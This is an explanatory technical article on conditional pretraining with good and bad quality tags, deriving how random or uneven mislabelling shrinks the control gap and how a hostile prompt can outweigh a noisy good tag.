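# How randomly mislabelled good and bad tags weaken control over a language model

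## What a quality tag does and how its control is measured

A quality tag is a special token that developers put before a piece of a language model's training text to mark it as good or bad. After training, a user can put the same token before a prompt, and the model then tends to produce text like the text that followed the token in training. Researchers call this method conditional training, or conditional pretraining when the tags are there from the start. A model can train on toxic or badly written text under the bad tag without reproducing it by default, because the user puts the good tag before the prompt.

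The method depends on the tags being right. Nobody can read billions of sentences, so a program assigns the tags, and programs make mistakes. If the program tags some bad text as good and some good text as bad, each tag stands for a mixture of good and bad text. Switching from one tag to the other then changes the model's behaviour less than it would with correct tags.

### One distribution per tag

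A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the tokens in a passage yields the probability of the whole passage, written p(x). *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model on sequences that each began with a "control code", a label for the source or kind of text that followed. Such a model learns p(x|c), the probability of the text given the code c. The training method hardly changes, since the code is just one more token in the context at every step. A single network learns one distribution per code, and the user picks a distribution by choosing its code.

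A model without tags holds a blend of the same distributions. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the blend out for a corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. With f standing for the source:

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

The untagged model averages the Wikipedia prediction and the Reddit prediction, weighting each by how likely the text so far makes that source.

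The same formula covers good and bad text. As an invented example, suppose that after the words "Your cooking is", "garbage" comes next with probability 0.001 in good text and 0.05 in bad text, and that the opening words leave a 10% chance that the passage is bad. The untagged model gives "garbage" a probability of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. A tag replaces the estimate of which kind of text this is, so the probability becomes 0.001 under the good tag and 0.05 under the bad tag.

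All of this assumes that the tags are correct, because p(x|good) is the distribution of text tagged as good, which otherwise differs from the distribution of good text. The model has no separate record of quality that could correct wrong tags.

### From a sentence to a tag and back

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure for quality tags that later work has built on. An invented sentence from a blog can serve as an example: "The bus was late again and the driver is an idiot."

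First, a scorer, which is a classifier or rule, rates each piece of text. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, a ready-made classifier that returns the probability that a comment is toxic. Detoxify was trained mostly on short comments, so they split their documents into sentences and scored each one separately. Suppose the bus sentence scores 0.83.

The threshold is the score at which the tag changes from good to bad. With a threshold of 0.5, the bus sentence gets the bad tag. The blog's next sentence, "We walked home instead", scores 0.01 and gets the good tag.

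The model then trains on the tagged document as one sequence, for example a bad tag, the first sentence, a good tag, then the second sentence. It predicts every token, including the tags, so it learns what tends to follow each tag and when each tag is likely to appear. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences untagged because they guessed that untagged text would otherwise be too unlike the model's training data.

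To generate text, the user puts the good tag at the start and lets the model continue. A model that has learned to predict tags can produce a bad tag partway through and then write text to match it, so Korbak and colleagues set the probability of the bad tag to zero throughout generation.

The scorer need not be a neural network. In the same paper, a pattern-matching detector looks for personal information, and a style checker rates Python code line by line.

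### The main forms of tagging

The simplest scheme uses two tags, good and bad. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) refines this with reward bins. It sorts scored text into several ranked groups, each with its own token, and sets the top token at generation. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a single warning tag, which it scatters only through text that scored as unsafe. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) uses source tags. It puts the site's web address before each document, and a user can later set a real or invented address.

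A source tag accurately records the address a page came from, but it can be a misleading sign of quality, because a respectable site may host abusive comments and a rough forum may host careful answers.

Some newer systems use much finer tags. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tag documents with an educational-quality score given to a tenth of a point. In their larger model, Castillo and colleagues replace the good and bad tags with a vocabulary of 844 features.

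### The control gap and the good-tag rate

The control gap is the difference in a measured behaviour between text generated under the bad tag and text generated under the good tag. If 20% of passages are toxic under the bad tag and 2% under the good tag, the gap is 18 percentage points. The 2% is a separate measure of behaviour under the good tag alone. Three invented models show how the two measures can vary independently.

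| Invented model | Toxicity rate, good tag | Toxicity rate, bad tag | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| B | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| C | 8% | 26% | 18 points |

The operator of a public chatbot who always uses the good tag should be indifferent between A and B, and should avoid C. Someone who wants toxic examples on demand, say to train a content filter, needs the bad tag to have an effect and will find B nearly useless.

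Some methods use both tags at every step. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) steers a large untagged model with a small tagged one. For each candidate next token, it compares the small model's probability under the desired tag with its probability under the undesired tag. Bayes' rule turns that comparison into the probability that the text is of the desired kind, which then raises or lowers the large model's preference for the token. In the cooking example, with good and bad equally likely beforehand, "garbage" gets 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05), or about 0.02, which sharply lowers the large model's preference for the word. If both tags had given the word the same probability, the result would have been 0.5, whatever that probability was. The steering therefore depends on the difference between the tags, and a small model that gives every token the same probability under both provides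 none, however clean its text under the desired tag.

Published measurements often cover only the good tag. For their main score, Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 passages under it, scored them and averaged the scores. We can learn a good deal about the chatbot operator's problem from this average, but measuring the control gap directly requires a second batch under the bad tag. They also graded the passages with the same scorer that had assigned the tags. This is convenient, but if Detoxify misses a kind of insult in the training data, it will probably miss it in the output too.

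The choice of statistic also matters. When good and bad text mix, an average score or the share of toxic passages changes in proportion to the mix, but a worst-case statistic does not. Lu and colleagues report, among other measures, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation independently has a 1% chance of being toxic, that measure is 22%; at 2% it is 40%, less than double (own calculation). Arithmetic about mixtures therefore applies most directly to a control gap measured in averages or per-passage rates.

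### Base rate, flip rate and two patterns of error

The base rate, π, is the share of the training text that is truly bad. It is probably small for harmful language. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), all the classifier-based filters removed less than 1% of sentences, though classifiers identify truly bad text only roughly.

Whether a text is truly toxic depends on an imprecise standard. Korbak and colleagues borrow a definition that begins "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment", and two careful readers can disagree about what is rude. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) allow for this in their theory of noisy labels, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. In their theory, even clean labels can be uncertain, and "noise" means the extra error that the labelling process adds.

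The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a piece of text receives the wrong tag. Datasets with the same flip rate can have very different patterns of error.

Uniform mistagging gives every piece of text the same probability ε of getting the wrong tag, whatever its content. Statisticians call this symmetric label noise, as does *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026). If a bug in the data pipeline swaps the tag on one sentence in twenty at random, a line from a bread recipe has a 5% chance of getting the bad tag, and a death threat has a 5% chance of getting the good one. At ε = 0.5, the tag would carry no information.

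Boundary errors occur mostly in text that scores near the threshold. "Only a clown would approve that budget" might score 0.47 against a threshold of 0.5 and get the good tag, though a careful reader would have called it rude. The death threat scores 0.99 and keeps its bad tag. Menon and colleagues describe a family of noise like this, in which a tag is most likely to flip when good and bad are about equally probable, and less likely to flip as either becomes more probable. They consider it a reasonable model of human labelling, since people make more mistakes on hard cases.

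Uniform mistagging puts outright threats among the good-tagged text, while boundary errors mostly add mild jibes that resemble some of the text already there. The contamination rates and the gap factor apply to the uniform case, which is easier to calculate.

A real scorer's errors may not be spread evenly across good and bad text. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a toxicity classifier's decisions on 4,000 comments, of which 316 were toxic. The classifier wrongly flagged 118 harmless comments and missed 120 toxic ones. Its overall flip rate is about 6%, but it erred on 38% of the toxic comments and only 3% of the harmless ones (own calculation). Uniform mistagging at the same overall rate would have missed about 19 toxic comments instead of 120. An overall error rate can be a very poor guide to the error rate on the rarer class, which in this setting is usually the bad text.

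### Where wrong tags come from

The obvious source of wrong tags is an imperfect scorer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the false alarms were political or emotional comments with no harassment in them, and the misses were indirect or rhetorical attacks. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) found that most false positives among web pages were pages that report on harm, as news coverage might, and so share much of their vocabulary with harmful pages. Scorers also disagree. *What Are They Filtering Out?* reports a 77% overlap between Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, and a second classifier. When two scorers give the same sentence different tags, at least one tag is wrong. Even with careful engineering, the best classifier in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) had an error rate of 11% against its reference labels.

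The threshold can produce wrong tags even when the scorer ranks every sentence correctly. Developers often choose it by custom. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) runs two versions of Detoxify at a "usual" threshold of 0.6, a value taken from earlier work with Perspective, and runs another classifier at 0.5. It also tries a second threshold for each classifier, chosen so that the share of flagged comments matches the share in the reference labels. If the right threshold for some purpose is 0.5 and the developer picks 0.6, every sentence that scores in between gets the wrong tag, and no other sentence does. These boundary errors all run in the same direction.

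Long documents can also be mislabelled in part, because one tag may cover text of mixed quality. Fan and colleagues give each document one quality score and, when a long document spans several training sequences, attach the same score to each. If a forum thread contains forty polite replies and two insults, a good tag mislabels the insults and a bad tag mislabels the polite replies. Which tag the thread gets depends on how the replies' scores are combined. Averaging them would probably give a good tag, while using the worst reply's score would give a bad one.

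Tagging each sentence separately removes most of this problem but gives the scorer less context. Korbak and colleagues note that whether a line of Python breaks the style guide can depend on the lines before it. Whether a sentence is sarcastic can surely depend on earlier sentences too.

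## Calculating how much control random mistagging removes

A developer who knows roughly how much of the training text is bad and how often the tags are wrong (the flip rate) can predict what fraction of the control gap will remain, provided the mistagging is uniform. The fraction lost can be much larger than the flip rate. A flip rate of 5% removes 10% of the gap when half the text is bad, but about 84% when 1% of the text is bad (own calculation).

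### Each tag as a mixture

Let G be the distribution of truly good text and B the distribution of truly bad text. With correct tags, a model learns G for the good tag and B for the bad tag.

With some wrong tags, each tag covers text of both kinds. The contamination rate α is the share of good-tagged text that is truly bad, and β is the share of bad-tagged text that is truly good. When errors strike at random, the bad text under the good tag is a representative sample of all bad text, and the good text under the bad tag is a representative sample of all good text. The tags therefore stand for these mixtures:

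good tag = (1 − α)G + αB

bad tag = βG + (1 − β)B

Now subtract the first line from the second. The B terms leave (1 − β) − α, and the G terms leave β − (1 − α), which is the same number with a minus sign:

bad tag − good tag = (1 − α − β)(B − G)

B − G is the difference that correct tags would have produced. Mistagging multiplies it by 1 − α − β, the gap factor.

The same holds for any behaviour that we measure as an average over passages. Let g be the toxicity rate of good text and b the toxicity rate of bad text. The good tag produces toxic text at a rate of g + α(b − g) and the bad tag at b − β(b − g), so the control gap is (1 − α − β)(b − g). Suppose the invented model A from the earlier table has its toxicity rates of 2% and 20% when the tags are correct. If a tenth of the text under each tag is mislabelled, the rates become 3.8% and 18.2%, and the gap falls from 18 percentage points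 to 14.4, or 80% of its original size.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves the same result for a gap between two groups of people. If a classifier's average outcomes differ by sex, for example, and some people in the data have concealed or misreported their sex, the measured difference between the groups is the true difference times 1 − α − β. An auditor who wants to keep the true difference below some limit must therefore multiply the limit by the same factor before applying it to the noisy data.

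Total variation distance shrinks in the same way. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of texts, such as all texts that contain an insult. The subtraction above holds for every set, including the one with the largest difference. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) uses this identity in the other direction, to reason from the noisy distributions back to the clean ones. Choosing a different yes-or-no test on the output cannot restore the lost gap, because mistagging reduces the gap by the same fraction for every such test.

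If α + β = 1, the two mixtures are identical and the tags do nothing. If α + β is greater than 1, the tags' effects are reversed, so the user can get the better text by setting the bad tag.

### From the flip rate to the contamination rates

A developer is more likely to have an estimate of the flip rate ε than of α and β. Bayes' rule connects them. Of all the text, a share π(1 − ε) is bad and correctly tagged bad, and a share (1 − π)ε is good and wrongly tagged bad. Together they make up q, the share of text tagged bad:

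q = π(1 − ε) + (1 − π)ε

The remaining 1 − q carries the good tag, and a share πε of all text is bad text among it. Dividing each kind of error by the size of the group it lands in gives the contamination rates:

α = πε / (1 − q)

β = (1 − π)ε / q

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give equivalent formulas. To get the gap factor in one expression, note that 1 − β = π(1 − ε)/q. Subtracting α and putting both terms over the same denominator gives

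1 − α − β = π(1 − ε − q) / [q(1 − q)]

The definition of q rearranges to q = ε + π(1 − 2ε), so 1 − ε − q equals (1 − π)(1 − 2ε). The result is

gap factor = π(1 − π)(1 − 2ε) / [q(1 − q)]

When half the text is bad, q is also one half whatever the flip rate, so π(1 − π) and q(1 − q) cancel and leave 1 − 2ε. The 2 appears because each swapped pair puts a bad passage in the good-tagged text and a good passage in the bad-tagged text, and both errors weaken control.

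People who evaluate classifiers call this quantity markedness. *Evaluation* (Powers, 2020) defines it as the share of positive predictions that are right, plus the share of negative predictions that are right, minus 1. If "positive" means "tagged bad", that is (1 − β) + (1 − α) − 1. Psychologists call the same quantity DeltaP and have found that it predicts well how strongly people associate a cue with an outcome. Powers pairs markedness with informedness, which is 1 minus the sum of the error rates on the two true classes, or 1 − 2ε here. His formulas for the two measures combine into the closed form above.

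Informedness depends only on the scorer's accuracy on good text and on bad text, while the gap factor also depends on how common bad text is. A scorer that did well on a balanced test set can therefore produce a nearly useless bad tag on a web corpus where bad text is rare, even if its error rates on each kind of text stay the same.

### Two worked cases

The table shows how uniform mistagging affects 100,000 passages, first in a balanced corpus and then in one where bad text is rare (own calculation).

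| | π = 0.5, ε = 0.1 | π = 0.01, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, tagged bad | 45,000 | 950 |
| Bad, tagged good | 5,000 | 50 |
| Good, tagged bad | 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Good, tagged good | 45,000 | 94,050 |
| α | 10% | 0.05% |
| β | 10% | 84% |
| Gap factor | 80% | 16% |

In the balanced corpus, mistagging affects both tags equally. If bad text always shows some behaviour and good text never does, correct tags would give rates of 0% under the good tag and 100% under the bad tag. With a tenth of the tags flipped, the rates are 10% and 90%.

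The second corpus has half the flip rate of the first, but its gap factor is only a fifth as large. Nearly all the loss comes from the bad tag. There are 99 good passages for every bad one, so a 5% error rate puts the bad tag on 4,950 good passages, compared with 950 bad ones. With the same all-or-nothing behaviour, the bad tag now produces the behaviour 16% of the time instead of 100%. The good tag produces it 0.05% of the time, against 1% for a model trained on the same text without tags. The good tag therefore still removes about 95% of the behaviour, even though the control gap has fallen by 84%.

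Model A's rates of 2% and 20% would become 2.01% and 4.9% at these settings, close to those of the invented model B, whose bad tag was nearly useless. A developer who measures only the good tag, as published evaluations often do, would probably not notice the problem.

Random flips move text between the tags without adding or removing any, so the overall distribution of text stays the same. The bad text under the good tag makes up (1 − q)α = πε of the corpus, and the bad text under the bad tag makes up q(1 − β) = π(1 − ε), which always add up to π. A model trained on the same text without tags is therefore unaffected by the flips. The fixed total also helps to explain why the flips affect the two tags unequally. The average of the two tags' rates of bad text, weighted by how much text each tag covers, cannot change. When the good tag covers 94% of the text, a small rise in its rate balances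 a much larger fall in the bad tag's rate.

The gap factor for other combinations is as follows (own calculation).

| Share of text that is bad (π) | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 10% | 92% | 67% | 49% | 28% |
| 1% | 50% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

When the base rate π and the flip rate ε are both small, the gap factor is roughly π/(π + ε). Half the gap is gone once the flip rate reaches the base rate, because there are then as many false alarms as correctly tagged bad passages. Toxicity is probably rare in web text, so the lower rows are the relevant ones there. Keeping 90% of the gap at a base rate of 1% would take a flip rate of about 0.1%, far lower than the scorers described so far can achieve.

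### Unequal flip rates

A scorer that errs more often on one class than on the other needs two flip rates. Let ε_B be the share of bad text that wrongly gets the good tag (misses), and ε_G the share of good text that wrongly gets the bad tag (false alarms). The derivation goes through as before, with

q = π(1 − ε_B) + (1 − π)ε_G

α = πε_B / (1 − q)

β = (1 − π)ε_G / q

gap factor = π(1 − π)(1 − ε_B − ε_G) / [q(1 − q)]

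If the fraction of text the scorer tags bad equals the fraction that is truly bad, then q = π and the gap factor is 1 − ε_B − ε_G.

Misses put bad text under the good tag, and false alarms put good text under the bad tag. When bad text is rare, the rate of bad text under the good tag is close to the miss rate, ε_B, times the rate without tags. If the scorer misses 5% of bad text, a model given the good tag still produces the bad behaviour about 5% as often as it would without tags. If the scorer misses 40%, the figure is about 40%.

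The toxicity classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* erred far more often on toxic comments than on harmless ones. If its errors had been random within each class, its tags would give α = 3.3%, β = 38% and a gap factor of 59%. Uniform mistagging at the same overall error rate would give almost the same gap factor, 57%, but an α of only 0.5% (own calculation). The good tag would therefore let through six times as much toxic text with the classifier's errors as with uniform mistagging.

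A change to the scorer can improve one of the two measures and worsen the other. Starting from π = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, suppose a developer makes the scorer more cautious about using the bad tag, so that false alarms fall from 5% to 0.5% and misses rise from 5% to 30%. The gap factor rises from 16% to 58%, but bad text under the good tag also rises, from 0.05% to 0.3% (own calculation). The chatbot operator should therefore refuse this change, although someone who needs the bad tag to work should welcome it.

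### What the calculation assumes

The first assumption is that, within each true class, tagging errors don't depend on the text's content. If they do, the mistagged text is not a representative sample of its class, and the difference between the mixtures is no longer a multiple of B − G. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (2024) makes the same assumption to show that the distribution for each noisy label is a mixture of clean distributions.

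Boundary errors violate this assumption in a fairly harmless way, because they make the formula overstate the loss of control. The bad text they put under the good tag is milder than the average bad text, so it raises the toxicity rate under that tag by less than α(b − g). The good text they put under the bad tag is rougher than the average good text, so it lowers the rate under that tag by less than β(b − g). However, a scorer that consistently misses one severe kind of abuse can leave the good tag more toxic than the formula predicts.

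Some guarantees for classifiers still hold when labelling errors depend on the text. In later work on such errors, Menon and colleagues prove that any learning method that converges on the best classifier for the noisy labels also converges on the best one for the clean labels. But this result concerns which class a text most likely belongs to, and it does not give a single factor by which a gap shrinks.

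The calculation also assumes that the model fits its training distribution. A language model minimises its training loss when it gives each continuation the same probability of following a tag as in the training data, including the wrongly tagged passages. Research on image generators supports this assumption. In *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018) studied generators trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. They point out that when the labels are noisy and the generator is flexible enough, the optimum is the corrupted distribution, so the generator produces images from classes that the user did not ask for. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* reaches the same conclusion for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps.

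Real training can fall short of the optimum. Thekumparampil and colleagues warn that label noise also lowers the quality of the images, which the mixture formula doesn't account for. A small language model might respond only weakly to its tags even when they are all correct. The gap factor would then apply to an already smaller gap, and it might not be exact, because the model might not underuse clean and noisy tags to the same degree.

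Finally, the calculation assumes two true classes, good and bad. Blanchard and colleagues allow the same example to occur in both. For instance, "You absolute monster" can be abuse in one thread and congratulation in another. But each occurrence must belong to one class or the other, while toxicity is a matter of degree. A developer can call everything above some threshold bad, but moving the threshold changes π, G and B. With more than two tags, a table of error rates between every pair of tags replaces the flip rate.

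The weights α and β apply to passages generated from the tag alone. A prompt changes them because its words are also evidence about whether the text is good or bad.

### What statisticians have proved about these mixtures

Statisticians call two such mixtures mutually contaminated distributions. Blanchard and colleagues developed their theory for a problem in nuclear safeguards. A detector that looks for neutrons also picks up gamma rays, and physicists want to train a classifier to tell the two apart, but they cannot get pure examples of either. A strong gamma-ray source gives a nearly clean sample, with a few stray neutrons from the background. But the fission events that produce neutrons also produce gamma rays, so up to about half of the "neutron" sample may be gamma rays. Similarly, when bad text is rare, the text tagged good is nearly all good, but much of the text tagged bad may also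 be good.

Their main condition is that α + β is less than 1. They note that one rate may be very close to 1 if the other is small enough. The second worked case, with β at 84% and α at 0.05%, meets the condition comfortably, so the bad tag still carries information even though most of the text under it is good.

Much of this literature asks whether someone can train or choose a good classifier using only noisy labels. Menon and colleagues answer the question for two common measures. One is balanced error, the average of a classifier's error rate on good text and its error rate on bad text. Guessing gives 0.5. They prove that

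balanced error on noisy tags = (1 − α − β) × balanced error on true classes + (α + β)/2

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows that mistagging multiplies each classifier's advantage over guessing by the gap factor. The order of the classifiers stays the same, so the one with the lowest balanced error on the noisy tags also has the lowest balanced error on the true classes. A developer can find that classifier without knowing α, β or π.

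The other measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random bad passage gets a higher score than a random good one, with ties counting half. The same formula holds for AUC, which we can show by drawing one passage from each tag. Both tags are right with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), in which case the bad-tagged passage scores higher with probability AUC. Both are wrong with probability αβ, in which case the bad-tagged passage scores higher with probability 1 − AUC. Otherwise both passages come from the same class, and the probability is one half. Weighting each case by its probability and adding them gives (1 − α − β) × AUC + (α + β)/2.

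Control can also be measured by AUC, which here is how often a passage generated under the bad tag is more toxic than one generated under the good tag. If correct tags would have given an AUC of 0.95, the tags in the second worked case would give 0.57 (own calculation). The same arithmetic applies to testing a scorer. If a developer tested a scorer with a true AUC of 0.95 against those tags, it would appear to have an AUC of 0.57 and might look broken. It would still score higher than one with a true AUC of 0.90, but only by 0.008, so detecting the difference would take a large sample.

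Ordinary accuracy is less dependable than balanced error. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages are bad, and that a tagging program misses 60 of them and makes no false alarms. A perfect classifier disagrees with 60 of the tags, while one that calls everything good disagrees with only 40 and so looks more accurate. Balanced error on the same tags is 0.3% for the perfect classifier and 50% for the other (own calculation). Menon and colleagues prove that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only equal weighting always keeps this simple relation between noisy and clean values.

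Programs rarely minimise balanced error directly during training. They minimise a loss, which is a smoother penalty for wrong predictions. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that the result still holds exactly if the loss is symmetric, meaning that the penalties for calling a given output right and for calling it wrong add up to a constant. With other losses, including the widely used logistic loss, extra terms appear that can move the minimum. A later overview, *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021), describes a use much like quality tagging. A program sorts unlabelled documents into two impure sets by their similarity to a list of keywords, and a classifier then learns from the sets as if the sorting had been correct.

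Noise also means that a classifier needs more data. *Learning from Label Proportions* (Scott and Zhang, 2020) gives error bounds that grow in proportion to 1/(1 − α − β) and fall with the square root of the sample size. Matching the bound for clean data therefore takes about 1.6 times as many examples at a gap factor of 80%, and about 39 times as many at 16% (own calculation).

Classifiers can do very well on noisy labels if they have enough data. Menon and colleagues trained one on a spam dataset after flipping 20% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other. Its balanced error on clean labels rose from 6.9% to 10.5%. On a balanced corpus, the same flip rates would leave a generator with only about 42% of its control gap (own calculation).

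A classifier only has to learn which kind of text each passage resembles more, and multiplying B − G by a positive number does not change that. The generator does so much worse because it has to reproduce the distribution of text under each tag. If 84% of the bad-tagged text is good, then 84% of what it generates under the bad tag will also be good, and more data with the same errors will only make it match that mixture more closely.

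## How a noisy tag competes with the prompt

Most users supply a prompt as well as a tag. A tag that is sometimes wrong is only limited evidence about what kind of text comes next, so a hostile enough prompt can outweigh it.

### The evidence ceiling

Suppose a tag describes the sentence that the model is about to write or complete. Let r be the probability, given the text so far, that this sentence is bad. The odds of bad text are then r / (1 − r). Under uniform mistagging, a bad sentence gets the good tag with probability ε and a good sentence gets it with probability 1 − ε, whatever the surrounding words are. By Bayes' rule,

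odds of bad text, given the prompt and a good tag = r / (1 − r) × ε / (1 − ε)

At ε = 0.05 the second factor is 1/19, so the good tag counts as 19-to-1 evidence for good text. Bad text is still more likely if the prompt favours it by more than 19 to 1, which means r is above 1 − ε, or 95%. This threshold rises to 99 to 1 at a flip rate of 1% and falls to 4 to 1 at 20%.

A perfectly reliable tag has no such ceiling. With ε = 0, the odds of bad text after a good tag are zero for every prompt that can still have a good continuation. A prompt that already opens with a plain insult may not have one. Perfectly tagged data would never contain a good tag followed by that opening, so the data would not determine how the model continues when given both.

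The formula for the gap factor also works for a single prompt if r replaces the base rate π. A 5% flip rate leaves 90% of the clean control gap when r is 50%, but only 16% when r is 1% or 99% (own calculation). Noisy tags therefore keep most of their effect on prompts where good and bad text are about equally likely.

### A mild prompt and a hostile one

In the earlier cooking example, the words "Your cooking is" left a 10% chance that the passage was bad, or odds of 1 to 9. With a 5% flip rate, the good tag lowers those odds to 1 to 171, a probability of about 0.6%. The probability that the next word is "garbage" is then 0.0013, compared with 0.0059 for the untagged model and 0.001 under a perfectly reliable good tag.

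Now suppose a prompt contains several abusive sentences, which make the next sentence 99% likely to be abusive too. The good tag lowers the odds of abuse from 99:1 to about 5:1, so the next sentence is still abusive 84% of the time. The table compares the two prompts (own calculation).

| Probability that the next sentence is bad | Mild prompt | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 10% | 99% |
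| Good tag, 5% flip rate | 0.6% | 84% |
| Bad tag, 5% flip rate | 68% | 99.95% |
| Good tag, no errors | 0% | 0% |

Longer hostile prompts can contain more evidence that a passage is bad. Suppose that whole passages are either good or bad, that 1% are bad, and that each abusive sentence is five times as likely in a bad passage as in a good one. If the sentences are independent evidence, an untagged model becomes more likely to continue with bad text than good after three abusive sentences, while a model with a good tag and a 5% flip rate does so after five (own calculation).

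Real models seem to combine evidence in roughly this way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave a chat model up to 128 examples of answers that fit an unwanted personality, such as a psychopathic one, while altering the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from that personality. In their account, the internal push changes the starting odds, the examples add evidence, and the two effects add on a logarithmic scale. Across five personality datasets, this account's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The behaviour changed slowly at first and then suddenly, and the internal push changed how many examples it took to produce the sudden change.

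A good tag should act like a fixed shift in the log-odds toward good text, equal to log 19 at a 5% flip rate. This is only an analogy, because Bigelow and colleagues did not test quality tags. They also found that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so a real prompt would probably need more abusive sentences to outweigh the tag than the simple count above.

### Blatant and veiled text

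Real scorers rarely miss blatant text, so the ceiling for such text is higher than it would be if the same overall error rate were spread evenly across all text. For veiled text, the ceiling may be much lower.

The strength of a good tag as evidence against one kind of bad text is the share of good text that gets the tag divided by the share of that bad text that gets it. The toxicity classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* passed 97% of harmless comments and 38% of toxic ones, so its good tag would be about 2.5-to-1 evidence against toxic text on average (own calculation). But the toxic comments it missed were veiled. If it missed only one blatant threat in a thousand, its good tag would be nearly 1,000-to-1 evidence against blatant threats.

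*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which measures toxicity in online discussions of AI, found a similar pattern. Its detector missed 24 of the 112 posts that people had labelled toxic. Ten of those used sarcasm or mild derision, and nine expressed contempt for AI-generated content, often by calling it "slop". Two contained a derogatory label in otherwise neutral text, and the other three quoted AI-generated text or vented without a clear target.

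Suppose, as an invented example, that the hostile prompt leads to blatant abuse 89.1% of the time, veiled abuse 9.9% of the time and good text 1% of the time. Suppose also that the scorer gives the good tag to 0.1% of blatant abuse, 40% of veiled abuse and 97% of good text. Under the good tag, the model then produces blatant abuse about 2% of the time and veiled abuse about 79% of the time. If the scorer instead mistagged 5% of each kind of text, the model would produce blatant abuse about 76% of the time (own calculation). More than 80% of the output is bad in both cases, but with the first, more realistic scorer, almost all of the bad output is veiled.

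### What training gains from the tag

The calculation so far assumes that the model gives the tag its full weight as evidence. But a model learns to use a tag only because the tag helps it predict text, and noise makes the tag less helpful.

Castillo and colleagues prove how large the help can be. Some training loss is unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable. They show that a control signal lowers the smallest achievable loss by

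I(text; signal | context)

This is the conditional mutual information, the average amount of information the signal adds about the coming text beyond what the context already provides. A model that ignores the signal cannot get below the higher limit. The proof covers any signal computed from a segment of text, so it also applies to a good or bad tag.

If the context already makes it clear that the next sentence will be abusive, a bad tag adds almost no information. Documents whose quality is obvious from the context therefore do the least to train the model to use the tag. A good tag after an abusive context would add a lot of information, but accurate ones are rare because good sentences rarely follow such contexts.

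The incentive to use the tag is also small when bad text is rare. If 1% of sentences are bad, a perfect tag can supply at most 0.08 bits per sentence, even if the context reveals nothing about which sentences are bad. For a 20-token sentence, that is 0.004 bits per token (own calculation), while a language model's loss is usually on the order of bits per token.

Noise reduces this further. Information theorists study random flips as a "binary symmetric channel", a line that transmits zeros and ones and flips each with a fixed probability. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, give the bound for such a channel and credit it to earlier work by Ahlswede and Gács. For text, a true class and a tag that flips with probability ε, it becomes

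I(text; tag) ≤ (1 − 2ε)² × I(text; true class)

A 5% flip rate leaves at most 81% of the tag's information, and a 10% flip rate leaves at most 64%. This bound holds separately in each context, so it also limits the conditional information in Castillo and colleagues' result. At a base rate of 50%, the gap factor is 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, so the incentive to use the tag falls at least as fast as the square of the gap factor.

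The actual loss can be much greater than the minimum set by the bound. If 1% of sentences are bad and the text always reveals which ones, randomly flipping 5% of the tags leaves about 46% of the information they carried about the text (own calculation).

Noise in the tags may slow learning. Training adjusts a model in small steps, each of which reduces the loss on a batch of examples. Using a noisy tag reduces the loss less, so the average adjustment is smaller, and each mistagged example pushes the model in the wrong direction. With enough training, the model should still reach the optimum, where it gives the tag exactly the weight in the odds formula. If training stops earlier, the model may give the tag less weight, and a milder prompt could then override it.

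The bound assumes that the text affects the tag only through its true class. Real scorers violate this assumption because they usually give the same sentence the same tag every time. A model can learn which words a scorer responds to, including words that mislead the scorer. Training may then reward using the tag as much as it would with correct tags, but the model learns the scorer's standard instead of the intended one.

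### A separate channel for control

Castillo and colleagues designed their system to strengthen this incentive and keep the prompt from interfering with the control signal. For their signals, they extracted features of the coming text, such as its topic or style, from the internal activity of another language model. A separate network, the encoder, processes these features. The network that writes the text can use the encoder's output but cannot change it, so words in the prompt cannot overwrite the signal there.

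They also spliced the training text so that the context would predict the next segment less well. They divided documents into segments, cut 15% of the boundaries between segments, and shuffled the text that followed each cut among the cuts. The segment after a cut usually comes from a different document, so the features are the best indication of its content.

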